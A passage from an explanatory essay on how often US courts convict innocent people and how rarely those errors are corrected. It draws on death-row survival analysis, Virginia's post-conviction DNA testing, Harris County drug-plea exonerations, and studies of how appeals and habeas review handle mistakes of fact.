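where dᵢ is the number of people exonerated at a given time after conviction and nᵢ is the number still under threat just before.

For the real prisoners, the cumulative chance reached 4.1% after 21.4 years, with a 95% confidence interval of 2.8% to 5.2%.

The method assumes that people who leave death row would have had the same future chance of exoneration as those who stay. That is reasonable for people who drop out of the data only because the study ended, but doubtful for the other large groups, prisoners who were executed and those whose sentences were reduced. Gross and colleagues expected executed prisoners to be innocent less often than those who remained, because the search for errors intensifies as an execution approaches. They expected people with reduced sentences to be innocent more often, for the reason given above.

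They therefore checked the estimate with a competing-risks analysis, which treats exoneration, execution and resentencing as rival ways of leaving death row. Within 21.4 years, a person sentenced to death had a 2.2% chance of exoneration under threat, a 23.8% chance of execution and a 48.3% chance of resentencing. The team then assumed that none of the executed prisoners would have been exonerated had they lived, and that the resentenced ones would have had twice the 2.2% chance:

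2.2% + (0 × 23.8%) + (2 × 2.2% × 48.3%) ≈ 4.4%

(The rounded figures shown here give 4.3%.)

The doubling is the most questionable assumption, but it is less extreme than it sounds. The 2.2% is low partly because half the group left death row before anyone could finish looking for errors. Doubling it gives the resentenced prisoners a 4.4% chance, which is also the calculation's average for everybody. If we give them only a 2.2% chance, the total falls to 3.3%. For the total to fall to 2.2%, we would have to assume that none of the resentenced prisoners would have been cleared if they had stayed on death row.

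The estimate could also be too high, because some exonerated people may be guilty. It would fall from 4.1% to 3.7% if a tenth of them were, and to 3.3% if a fifth were. However, the team also assumed that every innocent prisoner who stays under threat of execution for 21.4 years will be exonerated, which is surely too optimistic. 216 prisoners had been on death row for longer than that, and if even a few dozen of them were innocent, the estimate is too low. On balance, 4.1% looks like a cautious figure for death sentences, though its precision depends on assumptions about people whose cases nobody finished investigating.

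### The share that courts corrected

If 4.1% of the 7,482 were innocent, there were about 307 innocent people in the group. Officials had exonerated 117 of them, or 38%, by the end of 2004. Given the confidence interval for the innocence rate, that share could be anywhere from 30% to 56%.

This ratio is rough because its two figures cover different periods. The 1.6% is a snapshot that includes people who had only just arrived on death row, some of whom courts have exonerated since. The 4.1% is the share who would be exonerated after two decades of continuous scrutiny. It is fairer to compare the 4.1% with the 2.2% of prisoners who would be exonerated while under threat of execution within the same 21.4 years, given how often people actually leave death row. On that basis, courts correct slightly more than half of the errors, plus a few more among people who have left. But if a fifth of innocent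 prisoners fail to clear themselves even under continuous threat, the error rate is about 5.1% and the corrected share drops to around 43%.

There is fairly good evidence that most of these errors were still uncorrected in 2004, but weaker evidence that most will never be corrected. A reasonable guess is that about half eventually will be. That guess applies to the convictions that lawyers and judges examine most carefully, and ordinary convictions seem unlikely to do better.

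If the team's 4.1% rate applied to executions, more than 50 of the 1,320 people executed since 1977 would have been innocent. The team doubted the number was that high, because courts often remove uncertain cases before execution, but still thought it "all but certain" that several were innocent.

### Estimates for other convictions

The team also warned against applying 4.1% to other crimes. Police and prosecutors may pursue murders on weaker evidence than they would accept for a burglary, which would make errors more common, but there are no data to show whether this is true.

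The nearest comparison is D. Michael Risinger's (2007) study of death sentences from 1982 to 1989 for murders that included rape, where DNA is most useful. As Gross and colleagues report, he estimated that DNA would have exonerated 3.3% of the defendants by early 2006 if samples had been available in every case. It is reassuring that a different method gives a similar answer, but his estimate is based on only 11 exonerations, so chance alone allows a range of about 1.6% to 5.9%. Some of the same exonerations probably contribute to both estimates.

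In *Measuring Self-Reported Wrongful Convictions Among Prisoners*, Charles Loeffler, Jordan Hyatt and Greg Ridgeway (2018) surveyed state prisoners in Pennsylvania about their own convictions and estimated that about 6% were wrongful. Guilty prisoners have reasons to say they are innocent, and the survey could not establish what had happened in each case, so I would treat this as closer to an upper limit than a best estimate. But the survey does cover ordinary felonies and guilty pleas, which exoneration data mostly miss. Both figures are well below the 11.6% that researchers estimated from Virginia's testing of stored evidence in sexual assault cases.

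The law professor Paul Cassell argued in 2018 that such numbers are far too high. His paper *Overstating America's Wrongful Conviction Rate* proposes a range of 0.016% to 0.062% for violent crimes, with a central figure of 0.031%, close to Scalia's. Cassell combined the error rate at trials, the ratio of wrongful convictions at trial to those from guilty pleas, and the share of cases that end in pleas. He also argued that estimates of today's error rate must account for better forensic technology, which is a fair point against using convictions from the 1970s and 1980s to judge current courts.

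Estimates of the overall rate of wrongful conviction depend heavily on how many innocent people plead guilty. Suppose that 5,000 of 100,000 convictions follow trials, and that 1% of those 5,000 are wrong, so 50 innocent people are convicted at trial. If one innocent person pleads guilty for every five convicted at trial, the total is 60 and the overall error rate is 0.06%. If pleas are wrong as often as trial verdicts, the total is 1,000 and the rate is 1%. Known exonerations are a poor guide to which rate is closer to the truth, because people who plead guilty rarely get anyone to re-examine their case. Zalman and Norris criticise the literature on error rates in general for ignoring innocent people who plead guilty or making unsupported assumptions about them.

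George Thomas replied to Cassell with data from the North Carolina Innocence Inquiry Commission, a state body to which convicted felons can submit innocence claims. Using conservative assumptions about those claims, Thomas estimated an error rate of 0.125% to 0.5% in *Where Have All the Innocents Gone?* (2018), 4 to 16 times Cassell's central figure. Cassell replied in *Jurisdiction-Specific Wrongful Conviction Rate Estimates* (2018) that this was somewhat too high, and added an estimate for Utah that he took to support his original range. Any method based on claims will miss innocent people who never apply.

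### Corrections per year

The Registry first reported 147 exonerations for 2024, then found eleven more, for a total of 158. For 2025 it had recorded 97 by 6 April 2026, according to the text of its annual report in Levy (2026), *April 14*, a post on a blog about forensic errors. That is the lowest total in its annual reports since the one for 2013, which listed 87. The 2025 figure will rise as the Registry learns of more cases, so the fair comparison is with the 147 first reported for 2024, and 97 is a third lower.

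Annual exoneration totals swing for reasons that have little to do with how many errors courts are making, because one discovery can clear dozens of people at once. In 2022, 99 of the more than 250 exonerations were drug cases from Cook County, Illinois. Most of those were tied to Ronald Watts, a Chicago police sergeant whose team had planted drugs and weapons on people. In 2024, 17 exonerations involved misconduct by one Houston narcotics officer. Murder exonerations vary less from year to year, and the National Registry of Exonerations describes a steady rise in them from 1989 to 2024.

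Comparing these totals with the number of new errors requires a yearly count of convictions. Marquis's figure of 15 million felony convictions in fifteen years averages a million a year. The Justice Department's estimate for 2006, the last official count I would rely on, is similar, at about 1.1 million felony convictions in state courts. The table uses a round million convictions a year and the 158 exonerations for 2024.

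| Assumed error rate among felony convictions | Innocent people convicted per year | Exonerations as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 0.027% (Scalia) | 270 | 59% |
| 0.031% (Cassell's central figure) | 310 | 51% |
| 0.125% (Thomas, low) | 1,250 | 13% |
| 0.5% (Thomas, high) | 5,000 | 3.2% |
| 1% (illustrative) | 10,000 | 1.6% |

At a 1% error rate, officials exonerate about one person for every 63 innocent people convicted. With the 97 exonerations first reported for 2025, the ratio is one for every 103.

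The people exonerated in 2024 had spent an average of 13.5 years in prison, so their exonerations mostly corrected much older errors. If convictions, error rates and correction efforts had all been stable for decades, the yearly share would equal the ceiling in the earlier model. They haven't been, so the percentages are only a guide to scale. Cassell's figure is also for violent crimes, so applying it to all felonies is a simplification.

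Even so, the table shows how much the optimists' case depends on the error rate. Courts could be correcting half their errors only if they make about 300 a year nationwide. The Watts scandal alone produced more than 200 exonerations, although the convictions were spread over several years. If the lowest error rates were right, the wrongful convictions from one corrupt police team in Chicago would equal most of a typical year's national total for felonies. That seems very unlikely to me, so I think the share of wrongful felony convictions that are ever undone is probably a few per cent, or at most somewhat above ten.

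## What did testing find when it did not depend on a claim of innocence?

Most exonerations begin with a prisoner's claim of innocence, so innocent people who never make one are rarely counted. Finding their cases requires checking verdicts against physical evidence even when nobody has claimed innocence. Laboratories in Virginia and in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston, came close to doing this.

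### How the Virginia samples survived

Mary Jane Burton was a serologist, a specialist in blood and other body fluids, at Virginia's state crime laboratory from 1973 until the late 1980s. Before DNA identification, she could often establish little more than a stain's blood group. After testing a swab or a piece of stained cloth, she attached a cutting of it to the worksheet in her paper file. Some colleagues she had trained did the same. Her co-workers recalled that she used the cuttings in court to show jurors exactly what she had tested, according to *Post-Conviction DNA Testing and Wrongful Conviction* (Roman, Walsh and colleagues, 2012), a study for the Urban Institute, a Washington research organisation.

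The laboratory normally returned the rest of the evidence to the police, and officials destroyed almost all of it under state policy at the time. The cuttings survived because they were among the paperwork.

In 2001 a new Virginia law let convicted felons request DNA tests. The Innocence Project, a legal charity, asked the laboratory about Marvin Anderson's 1982 rape case, and its director found pieces of swab on a worksheet in the file. The DNA excluded Anderson, and the governor pardoned him in 2002. Tests on similar pieces then cleared Julius Ruffin and Arthur Whitfield, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission's final report, *Virginia Post-Conviction DNA Testing Program and Notification Project* (2019).

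In 2004 Governor Mark Warner told the laboratory to search a random tenth of its serology files for sex offences with surviving evidence. Staff found 31 cases to test, and the results led to the exoneration of three more men, all of whom the victims had misidentified. None of the three men had needed to request a test. The next year Warner ordered a search of the remaining files. Staff screened about 534,000, and only 3,051, less than 1%, held biological material that looked suitable for DNA testing.

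These files are unusually useful for measuring errors. Supervisors told Roman and colleagues that the laboratory assigned cases to its serologists at random, regardless of difficulty. Whether evidence survived therefore depended largely on who examined it. The testing also covered people who had never claimed to be innocent, whereas prisoners in Arizona, the other state in the same federal research programme, had to ask for a test.

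The sample is still only nearly random. It includes only cases in which police sent material to the laboratory, and the sexual assaults may include too many attacks by strangers. Victims are more likely to misidentify a stranger than someone they know, so these extra cases would raise the error rate.

### What the tests found

The federal grant paid for tests in 634 cases that had ended in a conviction for homicide or sexual assault. Some cases had several defendants, so there were 715 convictions in total. A private laboratory did most of the testing.

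The Urban Institute researchers then separated exclusions that supported exoneration from those that did not. A guilty man's DNA can be absent from a stain if, for instance, an accomplice or the victim's partner left it. The table compares their 2012 results with those of a second study, *Estimating the Prevalence of Wrongful Conviction* (Walsh, Hussemann and colleagues, 2017).

| Result of the DNA test | Homicide without sexual assault, 2012 | Sexual assault, 2012 | Sexual assault, 2017 |
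|---|---|---|---|
| No conclusion possible | 270 | 195 | 199 |
| Supports the conviction | 7 | 187 | 186 |
| Excludes the person, but not enough to support exoneration | 11 | 7 | 16 |
| Excludes the person and supports exoneration | 5 | 33 | 29 |
| Total convictions | 293 | 422 | 430 |

In 2012 the tests supported exoneration in 38 of 715 convictions, or 5%. They did so in 33 sexual assault convictions, which is 8% of all 422 or 15% of the 227 with conclusive results. Using the 8% figure means counting every inconclusive case as a correct conviction. That makes the courts look too accurate, because a swab with no detectable DNA is not evidence of guilt. The 15% figure is based on the assumption that errors are as common in the inconclusive cases as in the others. Too few homicides without a sexual assault had conclusive results to support any estimate.

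The first study relied almost entirely on laboratory files, which often contained little about the crime. For the second, the team looked for court records at 56 courthouses, seven of which no longer had the files. In one case, DNA had excluded one of two men convicted of a rape. The court file showed that his co-defendant had pleaded guilty and testified that both men took part, and that the excluded man had confessed to attempted rape. A urologist had also testified that the excluded man might have been impotent at the time. This evidence offered a plausible explanation other than innocence for the absence of his DNA, so the researchers stopped counting the result as support for exoneration.

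They made this change in 14 cases and never made the reverse change, though their summary table shows a net change of only 12. They also added five exonerations from similar files that the first study had left out. Of the 430 convictions involving sexual assault, 231 now had a conclusive DNA result, and 29 of those results (12.6%) supported exoneration.

The 231 are not representative of the 430, because tests worked better on newer cases and on those where the main conviction was for sexual assault rather than murder. Walsh and colleagues corrected for this with inverse probability weighting, which gives more weight to kinds of cases under-represented among the results.

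Suppose a laboratory tests 100 newer cases and 100 older ones. It gets results in 80 of the newer cases, of which 12 support exoneration, and in 40 of the older cases, of which 2 do. The raw rate is 14 out of 120, or 11.7%. But the newer cases supply two-thirds of the results and only half of the convictions. Each newer result should therefore count as 100/80 = 1.25 cases, and each older one as 100/40 = 2.5:

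weighted rate = (12 × 1.25 + 2 × 2.5) ÷ 200 = 10%

Weighting the real data lowered the rate of wrongful conviction from 12.6% to 11.6%, or about 50 of the 430 convictions. The method assumes that convictions of the same age and type are equally likely to be wrong whether or not the swab still yields a DNA profile.

### How firm is the 11.6%?

Walsh and colleagues say their estimates may be an upper bound, because some of the people whose results supported exoneration could still be guilty. The details of their review suggest this is a serious possibility. The final "supports exoneration" category contained 31 convictions, the 29 sexual assaults and two homicides. New information from court files supported the classification in 11, and five were the added exonerations. For the other 15, the team either found no file or found one that could not settle the matter.

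Among the cases where the team found relevant information, slightly more than half dropped out of the category. If half of the 15 unresolved cases also dropped out, the unweighted rate would fall from 12.6% to about 9%. If all 15 did, it would fall to 6% or 7%. The numbers are also small enough for chance to matter, since 29 out of 231 is compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 17%.

Samuel Gross, who led the death-row study, also pointed out in *Comment* (Gross, 2017) that Virginia may have obtained many rape and murder convictions without sending anything to the laboratory. If a smaller share of those defendants were innocent, the overall rate of false convictions was lower than the estimate. He concluded that the figure, even if overstated, adds to a growing consensus that 1% to 5% of convictions for serious felonies are false.

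The 11.6% could also be too low as an estimate of all wrongful convictions, because DNA can show that the police caught the wrong man but not that a sexual encounter was consensual. A man convicted of rape after consensual sex would match the sample, and his conviction would look correct. The figure is therefore a possible upper bound only on the errors that DNA can expose.

### Why many of the results led nowhere

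The programme eventually covered other violent felonies too, and tested evidence against 969 convicted people. Officials exonerated 13 of them, or 1.3%. That rate is a minimum, reached without statistical adjustment. It is about forty times Paul Cassell's central estimate of 0.031% for violent crime, although his estimate is for more recent convictions.

Even if all 13 were among the 29 people whose results supported exoneration, officials cleared fewer than half of the 29. By 2014, tests had excluded 80 suspects and 11 people had been exonerated, according to *VA's DNA Testing & Notification Project* (2014), a report by the Virginia public radio station WVTF. Many of those exclusions proved little, but in at least 16 cases, more than the number of exonerations, the DNA matched someone in the state's databank whom the original file did not name.

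The laboratory sent each result to the police agency that had investigated the crime and to the local prosecutor. Convicted people received a copy only on request, and often did not know that any evidence existed. According to the Washington Examiner's *Study*, a 2012 news report, laboratory officials saw their job as testing samples and left it to law enforcement to decide whether someone was innocent.

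In January 2008, Virginia's Forensic Science Board voted six to five against notifying convicted people about the evidence, according to Hunter's *Virginia Felons Notified of Possible Exculpatory DNA Evidence* in Prison Legal News. The state legislature then used that year's budget to require the Board to tell people that evidence existed and was available for testing, which is a much weaker message than telling them the DNA was not theirs.

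By then most of the convictions were at least twenty years old. Staff sent certified letters with postage-paid reply cards and searched databases for addresses. The Virginia Department of Forensic Science's *Overview* (2020) gives the outcome for the 969 people:

| Outcome | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Notified | 436 | 45% |
| Already dead | 280 | 29% |
| Not found | 253 | 26% |

A final check found another 289 convicted people whom staff had classed as ineligible when federal money covered only violent felonies. The state managed to notify 56 of them. It sent the last letters in January 2020, more than twelve years after the main round of testing began. The Virginia State Crime Commission concluded that similar projects should use the test results from the start to decide whom to notify first.

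Convicted people who learned that DNA had excluded them still had to persuade a court or the governor to clear them. In 2004, DNA excluded Arthur Whitfield from two rapes, and the state released him on parole that August. He had served more than twenty years after both victims misidentified him, and he did not receive a pardon until April 2009.

In the earlier model of correction, Burton's habit of keeping cuttings raised *s*, the share of errors with decisive surviving evidence. Testing everyone, whether or not they claimed innocence, then removed one obstacle to raising *a*, the share that someone successfully pursues, though someone still had to pursue the result.

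### The allegations against Burton

Anderson's case made Burton a hero in the press, although she had died two years before the laboratory found his swabs. Anderson thought of her as someone who "saw the future", according to Paviour (2023) on NPR, the US public radio network. But Paviour also reported a claim that she had altered evidence. The journalist Tessa Kramer had investigated Burton's practices, and the state began reviewing Burton's work in 2024. WVTF's *Crime Commission considers how to review more cases connected to DNA review* (2025) reports allegations that she mishandled evidence and gave inaccurate testimony.

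By 15 July 2026, staff had read all 7,545 files on cases Burton examined, according to the Virginia State Crime Commission's *Mary Jane Burton (MJB) Case File Review Status* (2026). They identified 5,124 named suspects and found signs that she had testified in 199 cases. The earlier DNA project had covered only 43% of those suspects. Staff had not yet established how many of the others had been convicted, or whether they were in prison, free or dead.

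A panel will then examine a selection of the cases: those of people who are still in prison, were executed or were exonerated, and every case in which Burton testified. The Commission analyst Roe (2026) explained in *Mary Jane Burton Review Panel* that the panel will judge the accuracy of Burton's work and look for a pattern of misconduct. It will not decide whether any individual was innocent. A finding that she misreported a blood group would therefore establish an error in the evidence, but someone else would have to challenge the verdict.

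The cases include those of eight men whom Virginia executed between 1986 and 1998. WHRO's *Landmark DNA case is among Virginia executions being examined*, a summer 2026 public radio report, names them and says the laboratory had not contacted their families. In an initial review of the eight cases in 2024, Shawn Armbrust, director of the Mid-Atlantic Innocence Project, did not find that Burton's involvement had affected the outcomes. Some rested heavily on other evidence. Timothy Spencer's was the first US capital murder conviction to use DNA, and a lawyer who had represented two of the other men did not dispute their guilt, because they had confessed.

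The allegations don't by themselves undermine the DNA results behind the 11.6% estimate, because Burton did not run those tests. If she had attached swabs to the wrong files, however, the DNA would have excluded guilty men. Mistakes of that kind can't have been very common, because 186 of the 231 conclusive results supported the conviction, and a swab from an unrelated case would almost never match the defendant. But the estimate is based on fewer than thirty results, so even ten misplaced swabs could distort it badly.

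The more damaging possibility is that Burton reported matches that were false. An honest serologist protects some innocent suspects by finding that their blood group differs from the attacker's. According to the figures in Roman and colleagues, 41% of people have type A blood, 10% type B, 4% type AB and 45% type O. If the police arrest an innocent man at random, the chance that he shares the attacker's type is

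0.41² + 0.10² + 0.04² + 0.45² ≈ 0.38

An accurate test could therefore clear up to 62% of innocent suspects. Suppose, as an extreme case, that Burton never cleared anyone, that other serologists would have cleared all of that 62%, and that prosecutors always dropped the case when a suspect was cleared. Only 38% of the wrongful convictions in her files would then have occurred under another examiner. For every 100 of her convictions, about 11.6 would be wrong and 88.4 right. Under another examiner, about 4.4 of the wrongful convictions would remain, an error rate of 4.4 ÷ (4.4 + 88.4), or roughly 5%.

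The true effect would be smaller, partly because the victim's own fluids often hid the attacker's blood group. Nobody has shown that Burton acted this way. But the calculation shows how 11.6% could be the correct rate for Burton's cases and still be more than twice the rate for Virginia as a whole. Random assignment spread the cases fairly among the examiners, but most of the study's sample came from one of them.

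It is also unclear which samples she kept. Even if all 3,051 files with usable material were hers, they would cover only 40% of the cases she examined. Many crimes leave no biological stain, which may explain most of the gap. Until the panel reports, the Virginia results are strong evidence that courts convicted far more innocent men of rape than they ever cleared, but weaker evidence of the exact rate.

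### Guilty pleas before the laboratory result

The errors in Harris County were simpler to identify. Police there tested suspected drugs with roadside kits costing about $2, and prosecutors accepted guilty pleas before the crime laboratory had done its own tests. Houston police arrested Harold Monroe on 7 April 2014 after a field test indicated cocaine, according to the National Registry of Exonerations. He pleaded guilty three days later and received 90 days in jail. On 16 April the laboratory tested the substance and found no controlled drug.

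Many of the people who pleaded guilty to something they had not done were in jail and could not afford bail, the Houston Press reported. Pleading guilty and serving a short sentence could get them out sooner than waiting for a trial.

The laboratory sent its negative reports to the district attorney's office, but the office had no procedure for passing them to the prosecutor once a case was closed. In another case described by the National Registry of Exonerations, a defendant named Jones pleaded guilty on 2 April 2008, and the laboratory found no cocaine on the seized pipe 13 days later. Nobody in the district attorney's office noticed the result until 2014.

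The backlog came to light that year after a reporter's call, according to Medill on the Hill's *Texas County Highlights U.S. Plea Bargaining Problem* (2016). The conviction integrity unit began tracing defendants. An audit by the district attorney's office going back to 2004 found 298 people with drug convictions whose samples contained no controlled substance. By the summer of 2016, courts had overturned 131 of the convictions and about 100 cases were still under review, according to the news report *Unreliable 'field' drug tests* (2016).

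The National Registry of Exonerations' *Exonerations in 2017* (2018) counted 31 of these exonerations in 2014, 44 in 2015, 48 in 2016 and 10 in 2017, or 133 in total. The Registry's later annual report, which Levy reproduced, counts nearly 140 people cleared in the four years ending in 2016. Either total is a little under half of the 298, even though a routine chemical test had contradicted every conviction. In 2018 the Registry thought most of the exonerations it could expect had probably already happened.

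Harris County found these errors because its laboratories kept testing after defendants pleaded guilty. The Texas Tribune (2017) described this as a precaution most other places did not take. Once a case is closed, officials usually have no need for the test, and without the test there is nothing to contradict the plea.

Imagine two counties that each take 10,000 guilty pleas to drug possession, with 300 of the defendants in each carrying something harmless. One county tests every sample and can find all 300. The other discards its samples after the plea, so it would find no errors whether it had convicted no innocent people or 3,000. Under Bayes' rule, the absence of discovered errors in the second county has a likelihood ratio of 1, so it should not change anyone's opinion of how accurate the county's convictions are.

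This made the national figures for 2016 misleading. Harris County had 48 exonerations in all that year, while Illinois, the highest state after Texas, had 16. Harris County's courts may have been less accurate than others, but its exoneration total is poor evidence of that, because so few other places did this kind of testing.

The same errors probably happened elsewhere. The ABA Journal's *298 Texas drug suspects pleaded guilty before lab tests* cites an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which found that dozens of cities, including Los Angeles, Philadelphia and Boston, allowed guilty pleas on field tests alone. According to the Equal Justice Initiative's *Roadside Drug Tests Routinely Produce False Positives, ProPublica Reports*, field tests were inadmissible at trial in nearly every jurisdiction the reporters examined, but at least 90% of drug convictions came from pleas.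 Authorities in Las Vegas found that 33% of cocaine field tests between 2010 and 2013 were false positives, and data from Florida showed a 21% error rate. These figures do not measure the share of guilty pleas that were false, because prosecutors may have dropped some of those cases.

Prosecutors in Portland, Oregon, vacated five convictions after a modest check of their own recent cases, according to the ABA Journal's *Houston police end use of drug tests that helped produce wrongful convictions*. Portland then began requiring laboratory confirmation before a plea. Harris County had already stopped accepting felony drug pleas without it.

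The number of exonerations recorded nationwide fell from 171 in 2016 to 139 in 2017, as Harris County finished its backlog. The National Registry of Exonerations attributed the whole decline to that county.

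## Do appeals catch mistakes of fact?

The errors in Virginia and Harris County were discovered because laboratories held physical evidence and tested it. Most convicted people have to rely on appeals instead. There is a serious argument that appeals can find mistakes without anyone searching every case.

Steven Shavell, a scholar of law and economics, set out the argument in *The Appeals Process as a Means of Error Correction* (1995). People who lose at trial often know whether the court got the facts wrong. If appeal judges are more likely to reverse a wrong decision than a right one, an appeal is worth more to the people whom the trial court wronged. If appealing costs the right amount, only they will appeal.

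Suppose 1,000 people lose at trial and 50 of those decisions are wrong. Winning an appeal is worth $100,000, and bringing one costs $20,000. The appeal court reverses 60% of the wrong decisions it reviews and 10% of the right ones. Before costs, an appeal is then worth $60,000 on average to someone with a wrong decision, so all 50 of them appeal. The other 950 don't, because an appeal is worth only $10,000 to them, less than it costs. The court corrects 30 errors. If it had reviewed all 1,000 cases, it would have corrected the same 30 errors and also overturned 95 correct decisions. Relying on appeals also saves society the cost of extra care in all 1,000 trials.

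All this depends on the reviewing court's ability to tell wrong decisions from right ones. Suppose it reverses 12% of wrong decisions and 10% of right ones. If an appeal costs $20,000, nobody appeals. If it costs $5,000, everybody does, and the court corrects 6 errors while overturning 95 correct decisions. If it costs between $10,000 and $12,000, only the parties who wrongly lost appeal, but 44 of the 50 errors still go uncorrected.

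The model fits civil disputes over money better than serious crime. A guilty person facing decades in prison has almost as much reason to appeal as an innocent one, and the state pays for a lawyer on the first appeal if the prisoner is poor. In Texas death penalty cases the direct appeal is compulsory, according to *Reversal Rates in Capital Cases in Texas, 2000–2020*, a 2020 study in the UCLA Law Review, so innocent defendants are no more likely than guilty ones to have one. In criminal cases, then, judges have to do nearly all the sorting of wrong convictions from right ones.

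### What appeal judges ask

A defendant can argue on appeal that the evidence was too weak to convict. Under *Jackson v. Virginia* (1979), US judges then view the evidence in the light most favourable to the prosecution and ask whether any rational jury could have found guilt beyond reasonable doubt, not whether they would have convicted. One confident eyewitness can be enough, because a rational jury could believe her. An innocent defendant whom she has honestly misidentified will therefore usually lose this argument.

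Jurors have the advantage of seeing the witnesses, but it is smaller than it sounds. Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo (2006) pooled experiments in which people watched or listened to strangers and judged whether they were lying. The judgments were right about 54% of the time. Watching closely helps even less when a witness is mistaken but sincere.

Judges are more willing to intervene over legal errors, but they must also decide whether the error mattered. If the prosecution violated the defendant's constitutional rights at trial, it generally has to show on direct appeal that the violation was harmless beyond reasonable doubt. For most other errors, the prosecution faces an easier test.

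Appeal judges weigh an error against the rest of the evidence, which may also be false. Suppose jurors start at even odds and hear three independent pieces of evidence. They give an eyewitness a likelihood ratio of 20, a matching blood group 2.5 and a jailhouse informant 4, which brings the odds of guilt to 200 to 1. The appeal judges decide that the informant should never have testified, but the odds without him are still 50 to 1, or 98%, so they call the mistake harmless. If the eyewitness's identification was in fact worth nothing, the true odds without the informant are only 2.5 to 1, or 71%, but the judges can't discover this from the transcript.

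In England, appeal judges deciding whether a conviction is "unsafe" must consider their own doubts, while a US court asks only whether a rational jury could have convicted. When there is fresh evidence, English judges often test their view by asking whether that evidence might reasonably have affected the jury's decision, which is a much better question for catching factual errors than the US one.

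In practice English judges have also been reluctant to second-guess juries. In *R v Pope* (2012), the Court of Appeal said that it would quash a conviction on the strength of a lingering doubt alone only in the most exceptional circumstances. A wider test lets judges act on their doubts, but it doesn't help if they have none. Under an earlier version of the test, the court heard fresh evidence in late 1987 about six men convicted of the Birmingham pub bombings. It dismissed their appeal in January 1988, saying that it had become more convinced of their guilt as the hearing went on. It quashed their convictions in 1991, after further evidence emerged about the police interviews and the forensic tests.

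### The limits on federal review

Congress narrowed federal habeas corpus in the Antiterrorism and Effective Death Penalty Act of 1996. If a state court has already rejected a claim on its merits, a federal judge can grant relief only if that decision

- was contrary to, or unreasonably applied, federal law that the Supreme Court had clearly established, or
- rested on an unreasonable view of the facts, given the evidence before the state court.

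The federal judge must also presume that the state court's factual findings are correct, unless the prisoner rebuts them with clear and convincing evidence.

"Unreasonable" means much more than wrong. Under *Harrington v. Richter* (2011), a prisoner loses if fair-minded judges could disagree about whether the state court was right. When the prisoner claims the evidence was too weak to convict, this test adds a second layer of deference. The state appeal court asked whether a rational jury could have convicted, and the federal judge asks whether a reasonable court could have answered yes.

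The justices still enforce these rules firmly. In January 2026 they reversed a federal appeal court that had ordered a new trial for a man convicted of attempted murder, as Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Reverses Retrial Order in Attempted Murder Case* (2026) reported. They did so again that June in the U.S. Supreme Court's *McCarthy v. Hernandez* (2026), a case about the disappearance of a six-year-old boy in New York in 1979. Their unsigned opinion refers to the "strict limits" on federal judges' power and criticises courts that have "chafed" under them. The justices occasionally rule for prisoners too. In *Whitton v. Dixon* (2026), they set aside a ruling against Gary Whitton. Florida's highest court had refused him a new trial because of the "overwhelming evidence" against him.

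In *Herrera v. Collins* (1993), the Supreme Court removed another possible ground for relief, new evidence of innocence. A Texas jury had convicted Leonel Herrera of killing a police officer. A decade after the crime, he produced sworn statements that his dead brother was the killer. Chief Justice William Rehnquist wrote that federal habeas courts exist to correct constitutional violations, not factual errors. He added that a retrial years later might be less reliable than the original because memories fade and witnesses die. That is a fair objection to reopening a case on late testimony, but it is much weaker when the new evidence is a DNA result.

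Rehnquist assumed, without deciding, that it would be unconstitutional to execute someone who had presented truly persuasive evidence of innocence. He wrote that the standard would be extraordinarily high and that Herrera's evidence fell far short of it. Texas executed Herrera four months later. Texas courts have since recognised innocence as a ground for relief under state law, using a standard that draws on *Herrera* and later federal cases. In *Ex parte Travis Cobb*, Presiding Judge Schenck (2025) was sceptical of drawing on those cases, though he agreed that Cobb should win.

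*Shinn v. Ramirez* (2022) concerned whether federal judges may consider new facts at all. An Arizona jury had convicted Barry Jones of murdering his girlfriend's four-year-old daughter. The prosecution's case depended on the girl having received her fatal abdominal injury during an afternoon when prosecutors said she was alone with Jones. Neither his trial lawyer nor his lawyer in state post-conviction review properly investigated the timing. After a seven-day hearing in which medical experts disputed the prosecution's timing, a federal judge ordered Arizona to retry Jones or release him.

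The Supreme Court reversed that order six to three. Arizona's lawyer had told the justices at the hearing that "innocence isn't enough here". The 1996 Act restricts new evidence in federal court when a prisoner "failed to develop" the facts in state court, and the majority held that Jones was responsible for his post-conviction lawyer's failure. Justice Clarence Thomas stressed the burden on the states when federal judges retry old cases. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, pointed out that a prisoner can hardly prove that his lawyers missed important evidence if the judge may not look at that evidence.

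The medical evidence helped free Jones only because Arizona's attorney general chose to act on it and agreed to vacate his convictions. Jones pleaded guilty to second-degree murder for failing to get the girl medical help, and left prison in 2023 after nearly three decades.

### How 200 innocent people fared

These rules suggest that appeals would be poor at detecting innocence. Testing this directly requires people who are known to be innocent and whose appeals came before the proof. In *Judging Innocence*, Garrett (2008) assembled such a group from the first 200 people exonerated by DNA testing in the United States, between 1989 and April 2007. He recorded the evidence at their trials, each claim they later raised and how the courts ruled on it.

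All 200 had been convicted of rape or murder, and all but nine had gone to trial. Mistaken eyewitnesses testified against 79% of them. Forensic evidence, mostly blood-group tests and comparisons of hairs under a microscope, featured in 57% of the cases. Informants testified in 18%, and defendants had falsely confessed in 16%. Many cases involved more than one of these kinds of evidence.

Courts issued decisions in about 133 of the cases, or two-thirds. They reversed 18 or 19 of those convictions (14%) before DNA proved the defendants innocent. Only about half of the reversals, or roughly 7% of those cases, rested on a claim about the facts.

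Appeals corrected mistakes of fact even less often than the total suggests. No court reversed a conviction because of a challenge to an eyewitness identification, although mistaken eyewitnesses were the most common source of error. None of the 200 exonerees brought a federal claim that directly attacked the forensic evidence. Half of those who had falsely confessed challenged the confession, and all of those challenges failed. A handful presented new evidence of innocence other than DNA, and none of them won a reversal. In many cases judges found that evidence of guilt outweighed a legal error, and they sometimes called that evidence "overwhelming".

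Challenges to eyewitness testimony can still be difficult to win. Ashby (2026), in *Supreme Court rejects Texas death row inmate's hypnosis appeal*, reported that in June 2026 the Supreme Court rejected an appeal by Charles Flores, a Texas death row prisoner. Flores had argued that his conviction rested on a witness who changed her recollection after an investigator hypnotised her.

The 14% reversal rate is well above the 1% to 2% that Garrett gave for criminal appeals in general. To test whether innocent people won more often than others convicted of similar crimes, he paired each exoneree with a randomly chosen case from the published decisions, with the same charges, state and period but no DNA test. Outside death penalty cases, courts reversed 9% of the convictions of people later proved innocent and 10% of the matched convictions.

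These figures matter most in Shavell's model. If an innocent person wins 9% of the time and a typical convicted person 10% of the time, a reversal has a likelihood ratio of 0.9. It is then almost no evidence either way about innocence, and no fee for appealing could make wrongly convicted people more likely than others to appeal.

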